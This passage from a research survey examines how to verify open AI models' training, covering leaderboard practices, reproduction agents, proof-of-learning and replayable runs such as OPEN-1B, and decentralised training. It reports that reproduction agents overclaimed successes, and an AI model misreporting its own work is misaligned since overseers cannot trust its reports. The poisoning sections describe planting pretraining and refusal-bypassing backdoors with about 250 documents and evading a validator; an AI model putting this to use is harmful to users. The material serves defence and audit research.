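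Open models also fared worse when the site almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open. The scores of models that are rarely shown rest on old contests against old opponents. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one the public can use, so an outsider who tries to reproduce a rank may be testing a different model.

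### Agents that reproduce papers

Reproducing a paper takes days or weeks of skilled work and earns little credit, so few people do it. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), the main venue for such work, accepted 16 papers this year, but AI agents can attempt far more reproductions than that.

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face ran a contest in which people used coding agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and about 36,000 claims. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23% of the papers.

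These figures reflect the agents and the available materials more than the papers themselves. Each paper had about 16 claims, so confirming one is a weak test. Many attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the agent had tested only a small version of the experiment. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the errors reported in papers were actually the agents' mistakes. Other reported errors were real, including a flawed theorem and a test that padding tokens had distorted, and some authors have begun making corrections.

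Closed models also make reproduction harder. ICML 2026 Agent Repro (2026), the contest's site, let participants replace a closed model with a similar open one and still count the result as a full reproduction, provided the closed model wasn't the subject of the paper. This is practical, but it tests whether the finding holds for another model and can't confirm the original numbers.

A smaller study, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is better for measuring what openness contributes. It covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result from each chosen in advance. Four agents tried to reproduce each result using whatever had been released with the paper, and another model graded the attempts from the agents' logs.

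| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | 33 | 15% |

The drop from the first row to the last is probably real. The drop between the first two rows could be chance, since for the best agent it is the difference between 14 papers and 9. Papers without code may also be harder for other reasons. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and stronger agents would probably do better. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights specifically for this work, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it hadn't seen.

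An agent's own report is poor evidence of success. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while the best agent underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Automated graders make mistakes too. In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found invented results in AI-written papers that an automated reviewer had accepted.

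Agents can also compare a paper with its code without running the whole experiment. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) did this for 100 randomly chosen papers. Code had been released for 87, but for only 8 papers could the agent find the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies. Researchers checked 120 of them and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so the reports are accurate enough to be useful to a reviewer. Economics journals often require authors to submit their data and code. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a similar check on 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460, counting those in appendices.

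A failed reproduction is harder to interpret than a successful one. In 76 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues graded, the agent followed the paper's method properly but got a number too far from the published one. They could not tell whether the agent had made a subtle mistake, the paper was wrong, or a different random seed and different chips had changed the result.

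## Checking that a model came from its stated data and method

Searching a fully open model's training data is useful only if those data produced the weights, and outsiders usually have to trust the developer about that. Even an honest company could be wrong if an employee had secretly added a few documents to the training data.

### Why publishing everything isn't proof

Software developers have a good solution to a similar problem, called a *reproducible build*. They write source code that people can read, and a compiler converts it into a file that computers can run. Anyone who doubts that the file came from the published source code can compile the code again under controlled conditions and compare the two files bit by bit. If the files match, nobody has to trust the developer about where the file came from. Users still rely on the compiler, on any outside code the program uses, and on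 someone having read the source code carefully.

Zingg and colleagues argue that language models have no practical equivalent. Their argument has four premises:

1. To confirm where a model came from, someone must check that the published code produces the published weights when it runs on the published data.
2. The obvious check is to train the model again, but because of rounding, training doesn't repeat exactly. Even an honestly trained model would fail a bit-by-bit comparison, so a mismatch doesn't show that the developer lied.
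3. Even if training did repeat exactly, very few organisations could afford to retrain a large model or obtain the same hardware.
4. The cheaper checks that researchers have proposed are too easy to fool, too expensive, or so far limited to small models.

They conclude that users still have to trust the developer, or some other party, about how it trained the model.

The third premise matters less if many people can share the cost of a check. Zingg and colleagues doubt a second objection, that publishing everything discourages cheating even if the checks are imperfect. Software developers have good reason not to publish a file that doesn't match their source code, because anyone can rebuild it and expose them, but this deterrent is weak when cheating is unlikely to be caught.

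Outsiders can check a developer's stated training data by retraining the model for a short stretch between two published checkpoints and seeing whether they end up with roughly the same weights. A developer who had replaced half of the data would run a real risk of being caught, but a small change would be much more likely to go undetected.

### How small a change can matter

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave most of the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with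 ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger, using a measure called perplexity. They counted a rise of 50 points as a success, and perplexity rose by over 200 in the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents.

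The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed about the same, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

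Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A model with this backdoor could refuse 196 of 200 dangerous requests in a safety test, then comply with most of them once someone added the trigger.

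These results mean that a check on training data may have to detect a change of less than two parts in a million. They don't show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of a finished chatbot, because the pretraining backdoor only produced gibberish and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with a Pythia model, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

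### Checking samples of the training

The first proposal for a cheap check came from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data it used at each step. A checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. Because training doesn't repeat exactly, the checker allows for a small difference:

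distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the checker's version and δ is the tolerance. To save computing power, the checker repeats only the stretches of training where the weights changed most, because faked records tend to contain unusually large jumps.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), the same group with one new colleague, later found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the tolerance and the partial checking both leave room for false proofs. They also found that a provably secure version of proof-of-learning would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning.

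*Proof-of-training-data* is aimed more directly at the question of which data a developer used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, based it on their finding that a model is briefly better at predicting passages it has just trained on. They measure this for each passage:

memorisation = average error on unseen passages − error on this passage

In a made-up example, the average error on unseen passages is 3.0 at two consecutive checkpoints. The developer says it trained the model on a certain passage between them, and the error on that passage falls from 2.98 to 2.70. Memorisation, the gap between the two errors, therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.30, which supports the developer's claim. If the developer had skipped the passage or invented the second checkpoint, there would probably be no such rise. The checker needs to test only about 1% of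 the passages.

A dishonest developer might instead train the model first and then construct a false dataset that seems to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer therefore can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights.

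In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, these tests detected invented checkpoints and could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia's published checkpoints. The new tests needed about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting any parts of the training the checker decides to repeat.

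The main weakness is that a checker can't test whether a model memorised a passage they don't know about. Undisclosed data may still cause an unusually large change in the weights, or show up when the checker repeats part of the training. Choi and colleagues detected additions this way, but those additions increased the data in one stretch of training by 5% or 50%. They acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, because nobody can fix the data in advance.

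Proof-of-training-data is still useful against bigger lies. For example, a developer that claimed to have left out all text about computer hacking would have trouble hiding that a large share of its data was on that subject.

### Repeating or proving the whole calculation

A check that requires identical results leaves no margin of error for a cheater to exploit. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for customers who pay others to train a model. The customer gives the same job to two companies and compares hashes of the finished models. If the hashes differ, at least one company has made a mistake or cheated, and a referee can find out which without repeating the training.

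Suppose the job has 160,000 steps. Each company sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 8,000 steps. The companies repeat those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 400 steps, then 20, then one. Within that step, they compare hashes for each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The referee finds the first operation for which the companies had the same inputs but different results, and performs it to see who was wrong. The repeated training adds only

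1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … ≈ 5.3%

to each company's work.

Having two companies do the job at least doubles the total cost, and the check works only if at least one of them is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. To challenge a model that is already public, an outsider would have to repeat the entire training run. One such challenger would be enough, and anyone could then settle the dispute with little computation and without having to trust the challenger.

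A *zero-knowledge proof* would let outsiders check how a model was trained without repeating the training. The developer would publish a short mathematical proof that it ran the stated program on the stated data, and anyone could check the proof quickly without seeing the data. But Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing power as running the program itself. For a model with 125 million weights, proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a run of 80,000 steps would take over two years, and larger models would take much longer. Arun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Zingg and colleagues also judged in October 2026 that such proofs take too much computing power.

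*Attested training* relies on chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where the machine's owner can't secretly change a program. When training starts, the chip calculates a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The code also records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Anyone with the published files can hash them and compare the results with the signed report.

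Users then have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area. Zingg and colleagues report that attested training has so far worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, although newer Nvidia chips with protected areas may remove that limit. Attesting only the fine-tuning would help an outsider who suspects that a developer trained its model on a safety test at that stage.

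| Check | What the checker relies on | Computing cost | Would it reveal 250 undisclosed documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | A tolerance that is hard to set | Repeating selected stretches | Probably not |
| Proof-of-training-data | Knowing which passages to test | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches | No |
| Refereed recomputation (Verde) | One honest party repeating the run | At least one more training run | Yes |
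| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics | At least 10,000 times the training | Yes |
| Attested training | The chip's manufacturer and its security | Training on suitable chips | Yes, if nobody has broken the protection |

### OPEN-1B, a run that anyone can replay

Refereed recomputation requires honest parties to get exactly the same numbers on different machines. The researchers behind Verde, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, built a software library called RepOps for this purpose. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used RepOps to train OPEN-1B so that outsiders can repeat the training run one step at a time.

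The deterministic modes of standard software give identical results only on the same kind of chip, and an auditor may have a different kind. RepOps gives identical results on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips, partly by always adding numbers in the same order. Some chips also calculate a × b + c by rounding once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

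The auditor also needs the same data in the same order. Training software usually divides data among chips in a way that depends on the number of chips. Donaghy and colleagues instead use the random seed and the list of data files to arrange all the text in one sequence of passages before dividing it up. With 48 chips, the first would take passages 0, 48, 96 and so on, and the second would take 1, 49, 97 and so on. An auditor can therefore reconstruct the same sequence on one machine.

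At every step, the cluster also calculated a hash from the data, the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training. To check a step, an auditor loads the model as it was just before that step and works through the 48 chips' passages one chip at a time. The audit software adds up the resulting changes in the same order as the cluster, first within each group of eight chips and then across groups. It then updates the weights and calculates the hash. If a single bit differs from the original run, the hash won't match the published one.

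Donaghy and colleagues write that the run produces a single final hash that proves how they trained the model. The hash proves this only if someone has replayed the steps leading up to it. A dishonest developer could publish hashes from a run that didn't use the stated data or method, and nobody could tell from the hashes alone.

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, including 27.8 days of training. The developers had to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints, and they confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before. This is good evidence that the cluster could reproduce its own results, though matching results from independent auditors on different hardware would be more convincing.

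The training was 5.2 times slower than with standard software on all 48 chips, and 6.8 times slower on eight. These figures understate how much exact reproducibility slows training, because OPEN-1B's training used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic and the standard version used 16-bit ones. When both used 16 bits, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on eight chips. The comparisons also leave out the hashing, which took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of this time by calculating the hashes on the graphics chips.

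Arun and colleagues had earlier measured a slowdown of only about 60% for a Llama model with about a billion weights on a single older chip. The slowdown evidently depends a lot on the hardware and on how well the standard software uses it.

Because of the expense, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after pretraining. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet practical for the most capable models, and few developers would accept such a large slowdown for a commercial product.

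### What auditors still have to accept

Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as "proprietary". They provide it to auditors, but Gensyn controls the terms on which others may read, change or share it. An auditor who can't inspect the library has to trust the company that trained the model to supply honest software for checking it. A fault in RepOps could also affect the original run and every replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match.

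Auditors can partly guard against this by running the same operations in standard software, which should give nearly identical results. This would expose large errors but not necessarily small ones. A better safeguard would be a second, independently written library that follows the same ordering and rounding rules and produces the same hashes.

The other limitation is that Gensyn published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only every 100 steps. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a set of weights but not to recreate them, so checking step 4,250 requires starting from the checkpoint at step 4,200 and replaying 50 steps. It therefore makes sense to replay all 100 steps from one checkpoint to the next and compare every hash.

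On one machine with eight H100 chips, the original software processed about 40,000 tokens per second. If a single chip worked at an eighth of that speed, it would take about 16 minutes to replay a typical step, 26 hours to replay 100 steps, and two and a half years to replay the full run. An ordinary home computer would need much longer.

### How many checks are enough

Donaghy and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many auditors, each checking different steps. How many checks the auditors need depends on how they choose the steps and on what the developer might have changed.

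The hardest case is a single altered step. A developer might, for example, edit the weights directly at one point and then continue training normally. If auditors pick single steps at random, without coordinating, the chance that all n checks miss the altered one is

(1 − 1/80,957)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding it, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/80,957) ≈ 242,500

That is about three times the number of steps in the whole run, because auditors who choose at random often repeat each other's work. If a coordinator assigns each step to someone, 80,957 checks are certain to find the altered step. In practice, the coordinator would assign the 810 stretches between checkpoints. With 810 auditors using one H100 chip each, the whole audit could take under three days, even allowing for the longer steps near the end of training.

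Undisclosed documents are much easier to find if they are spread throughout the run. Suppose an employee had secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points. Ten randomly chosen stretches contain about 1,000 steps, and the chance that none of the 250 documents falls within them is

(1 − 1,000/80,957)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

So ten auditors would have a better than 95% chance of exposing the change. The employee could try to avoid this by putting all the documents into one step, but that might weaken the backdoor. In experiments with Pythia, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because a model has to be trained on them over several separate steps.

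These calculations assume that auditors report honestly. A false report of a mismatch does little harm, because anyone can replay the same stretch and disprove it. A false report of a match is more dangerous, because others may not check that stretch again. The developer could volunteer under another name to check the steps it had altered. Assigning each stretch to two or three unrelated auditors would reduce this risk but double or triple the computation.

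### What a perfect check would leave unknown

If auditors replayed every step of OPEN-1B's pretraining with software they trusted and every hash matched, they would know that Gensyn pretrained the model on the published data in the way it described. They would still need to check whether the data were safe. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, faithful training could produce a backdoored model that passed the audit.

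Gensyn combined four public datasets with a total of 332 million documents. It applied a few simple filters but mostly relied on the work of the datasets' creators. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, that would be about one in 1.3 million. Auditors could search for a trigger phrase if they knew what it was, but they probably wouldn't know.

Attackers can also make poisoning harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which the harmful text never appeared word for word in the training data, and other work on encrypting a hidden ability so that only the trigger unlocks it. A theoretical proof also shows that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights.

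After an audit, the auditor would know exactly which text could have caused a bias, but nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present, though they acknowledge that it doesn't remove them.

Even if auditors found a poisoned document, they might not be able to tell who was responsible. The developer could have planted it, or a stranger could have posted it on a website that the developer later copied in good faith. An exact replay can show that the developer disclosed the document, but not whether the developer knew what it would do.

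A developer can also influence a model by choosing the training data and their order. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers publish a hash of a large pool of data in advance, then use random numbers from a public source to select the training documents and their order. A dishonest developer would have to put more poisoned documents in the pool to be sure that enough were selected, which might make them easier to find. Nobody has yet established how well this would work or whether it would make models less capable.

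Finally, a language model can produce text that was never in its training data, so a developer could train one on harmless documents, prove every step of the training, and still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

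## Training one model on many owners' computers

Hundreds of auditors could share the work of checking a model like OPEN-1B. Several companies have also tried splitting the training among computers that have different owners and are connected only by the internet. If this works on a large scale, people could jointly build models that none of them could afford alone, and publish as much about the training as they liked.

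### Why training normally needs one building

When many chips train a model together, each starts a step with the same weights and uses its own batch of text to calculate how to change them. The chips then average these changes and apply the result before starting the next step. In a data centre this may happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

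For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes takes up 144 gigabytes. Machines in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second, so they need only a few seconds to share it. Over an internet connection that downloads 500 megabits a second, it takes

(144 × 8,000 megabits) / 500 = 2,304 seconds, or about 38 minutes

Training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, took about 40 seconds of computing per step. If participants had exchanged full updates at every step, their chips would have been idle more than 98% of the time. Home connections are worse because they upload slowly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

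Ordinary training also stalls when a single chip fails. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from the last checkpoint, but someone coordinating volunteers can't replace a machine whose owner has switched it off, and has to expect owners to do this constantly.

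Large companies train models across several of their own sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. They call this distributed training and reserve "decentralised" for runs that pool a community's computers with no central coordinator. By that definition, nobody had completed a fully decentralised run when they wrote, and a company leads each of the projects below.

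### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to avoid most of the communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each participant train alone for hundreds of steps before anyone exchanges anything. One round works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same shared weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the text, for 500 steps in the main experiment.
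3. Each subtracts its new weights from the shared ones to find how far its copy has moved.
4. The participants average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and start the next round.

In symbols, θ is the set of shared weights, θᵣ is participant r's copy after its local steps, and R is the number of participants:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

The number α sets the size of the shared step. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants end up with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.53. Subtracting each result from the starting value gives 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03, which average 0.02. If α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.48, the average of the three copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one.

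DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million weights across eight participants with 500 times less communication than ordinary training on the same amount of text. Its perplexity on new text, a measure of prediction error, was slightly lower, at 15.02 against 15.30. Ordinary training with eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights.

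DiLoCo participants still send a number for every weight. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo, in which each participant sends only its largest changes and saves the rest for later:

total = Δᵣ + β × leftover from earlier rounds

message = the largest entries in the total, rounded

new leftover = total − message

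The number β, usually 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. If a weight moves by a small amount in the same direction every round, its leftover will grow large enough to send, so its changes are delayed but not lost.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million weights and eight participants. SparseLoCo reached a prediction error (loss) of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo. With SparseLoCo, each participant sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with 2.5 terabytes in ordinary training. Its advantage over DiLoCo is surprising because it sends less data. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the leftovers serve the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, and they found the same advantage in models with up to 2 billion weights.

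Covenant AI, where two of the four researchers work, then used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants trained for 30 steps at a time and sent 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a message was about 2 gigabytes instead of 144. With these smaller messages sent only once every 30 steps, each participant uploaded roughly 2,000 times less than with full updates at every step.

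Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average after 20 minutes of training, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. This doesn't fit the connection speeds they give, because uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes 143 seconds by itself. Perhaps the speed limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips rather than to the whole participant.

### The runs so far

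Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI described in March 2026, appears to be the largest model that anyone has finished pretraining over the internet. The test averages below combine seven scores, all of which Lidin and colleagues measured with EleutherAI's evaluation library.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Who took part | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants, up to 14 at once | 57.7% on the seven tests | Weights |
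| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 49.0%, for the first run | Weights |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | None in pretraining; it started from a finished model | More than 800 machines | Possibly worse than the model it started from | Weights |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips; at least 70 participants | 69.6% | Weights, intermediate checkpoints and a chat version |
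| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | Anyone whose machine passed an automatic check; 330 machines | Training loss close to that of a central run | Training code and a live dashboard |

For comparison, Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. K2, a fully open model with 65 billion weights, averaged 69.3% after 1.4 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B used slightly less computing power than K2 and did about as well, so training over the internet can't have been a severe handicap. But the two models learned from different text, and Covenant's developers finished with a short phase of better data, over a quarter of it instructions. Those differences could have hidden some loss of quality. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by current standards.

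The earlier runs did worse. INTELLECT-1 scored below the smaller Llama 2 7B (61.3%), which was trained on twice as much text. Consilience got 24.2% on a multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing.

To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and trained it further by rewarding good answers. This kind of training is easier to spread across many computers because most of them only generate practice answers. They can use a version of the model that is a few steps old, and they don't have to exchange updates with each other. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they caution that the cause may be this type of training in general. Prime Intellect trained its next model,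 INTELLECT-3, centrally, so that model's success is not evidence that decentralised training works.

Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant had to hold the entire model. That takes eight expensive data-centre chips, which in practice excluded people with home computers. Pluralis Research removed this requirement by splitting its model into seven stages and giving each machine only one. Each machine sent its results, compressed about a hundredfold, to a machine holding the next stage. Most contributors used ordinary consumer graphics cards. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, each about once every hour and a half.

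Pluralis also trained a version of its model centrally, and comparing the two is a better test of the effects of decentralisation than comparing Covenant-72B with K2. The decentralised version had only slightly higher prediction error, but its training was 63% as efficient as training on Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre.

### Catching faulty and dishonest contributors

A company that trains a model in its own data centre knows who controls the chips, but a project that lets strangers join may not. It may receive useless updates from broken machines, copied updates from people who want payment without doing the work, or harmful updates from people who want to damage the model. Covenant AI pays contributors in cryptocurrency, so they could profit from copying if nobody checked their updates.

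Its system, Gauntlet, uses a *validator*, a program that scores the updates before the participants combine them. The validator tries an update on the shared model and measures the change in prediction error on a small batch of text:

score = error before the update − error after it

The validator measures how much an update lowers the model's error on the text assigned to the participant and on other text. Suppose an update lowers the error from 2.50 to 2.46 on the assigned text and from 2.50 to 2.48 on other text. The larger gain on the assigned text suggests that the participant did the assigned work. An update copied from someone else would tend to help no more on the copier's assigned text than on other text, and the validator gives a negative score if an update helps less on the assigned text.

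Scoring every update thoroughly would take too long, so the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of everyone. It also runs quick checks on all participants, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. It then selects up to 20 updates, and the software scales down any that are unusually large so that no participant can dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates and 17 of those were used.

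These checks should catch broken machines and most copying, but probably not a careful saboteur. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor that left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. A Covenant participant trained on 5,760 passages per round. Someone who added 25 poisoned passages in each of ten rounds would alter less than 0.5% of their own work, and their updates would still improve the model on the text assigned to them, so they should pass the validator's checks. The score doesn't measure whether an update contains a backdoor, though the backdoor might not survive averaging with 16 other updates or the removal of all but the largest changes.

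For the same reason, the score can't show which text a participant used. An outsider could search the text that Covenant AI assigned for the 200 dangerous requests, but any participant could have added them privately.

Projects like INTELLECT-2 need a different check because their contributors send back answers instead of updates. A contributor might run a smaller model and claim that its answers came from the right one. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to detect this. While the contributor's machine generates an answer, it records a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the checker already has the full text and can process all the words together.

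A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so an answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 80 kilobytes. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

The fingerprint depends on the text and the model that processed it, but not on how the contributor chose the words. A contributor could generate 50 answers with the right model and send back only the one that suited them. They could also write an answer themselves, run it through the model and submit a fingerprint that matches. Catching this would take a further check, such as testing whether the model was likely to have chosen those words.

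*TOPLOC* may be more useful outside decentralised training. If companies that host open-weight models supplied fingerprints, a researcher renting a model from them could check a sample of its answers on another machine. The method can't help with closed models because the checker needs the weights.

### What outside researchers gain

Covenant AI released checkpoints of its 72-billion-weight model from throughout pretraining under a permissive licence, so researchers can study when behaviours appeared. The company also trained the model on public web text and published the settings it used, and few models of this size are released with as much material.

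But none of this requires pooling many owners' computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open run that uses computing power donated by a foundation. The model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Anyone can follow the training live, and before it finished, the developers published a prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark, which outsiders can compare with the result. The planned run uses 18 trillion tokens and about five times as much computing power as Covenant-72B.

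Decentralised runs are also harder to repeat exactly. The result depends on who took part in each round, which text they had and which updates the validator chose, so a second attempt with different participants would produce a different model, much as a different random seed does. Covenant AI also changed its training plan during the run. When fewer people than expected took part, it stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps so that training could go on longer, and near the end it reduced α from 1 to 0.65 because progress had stalled.

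Researchers could still audit such a run if they had the updates that participants sent. Covenant-72B took roughly 92,000 accepted updates, estimated from the size of the training text and of each participant's share. At 2 gigabytes each, they total about 180 terabytes, which would cost a little over $2,000 a month to store at Hugging Face's price for extra public space. With the updates and a record of the validator's choices, an auditor could repeat all the averaging without doing any training, and confirm that the published checkpoints followed from the updates.

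To check whether an update was honest, the auditor would have to repeat one participant's 20 minutes of training on similar chips. They would also need that participant's leftovers from earlier rounds, which never leave the participant's machine. Unless everyone used software that permits bitwise replay, the auditor could expect only an approximate match, and relying on approximate matches made earlier checks on training easy to fool. Participants uploaded their messages to their own storage accounts, so the record lasts only if they keep it or someone else copies it.

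Some of the hoped-for advantages of decentralised training would make audits even harder. Kryś and colleagues suggest that it could draw on private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, that owners would never hand over to a developer. Each owner would train on the data locally and share only the model updates. That might make a better model, but nobody could search all of its training data.

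Pluralis wants to restrict access to the weights. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever has all the weights, and they plan further measures to prevent any participant from extracting them. The people who trained the model could then charge for its use, which would give them a reason to take part. But outside researchers would be no better off than with a closed model, and there might be no developer who could grant them special access. Pluralis's own servers save checkpoints of the current run, so for now the company can presumably assemble the complete model.

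### Who answers for the model, and who can stop a run

When one company trains a model, regulators and injured users know whom to approach. In a decentralised run, one party may write the software, another may choose the data, and dozens may supply the chips, with a network paying the suppliers. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised run could leave no obvious party to hold accountable and nobody able to switch it off.

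The existing runs haven't reached that point. Covenant AI chose the design, the text and the licence, then fine-tuned and released the chat version, so it seems reasonable to treat the company as the developer. The contributors did most of the computing, but each supplied only about a seventeenth of a typical round and had little say over the result. A saboteur would be an exception, but might be hard to identify because Covenant AI counted participants only by their blockchain account numbers, and those accounts can change hands.

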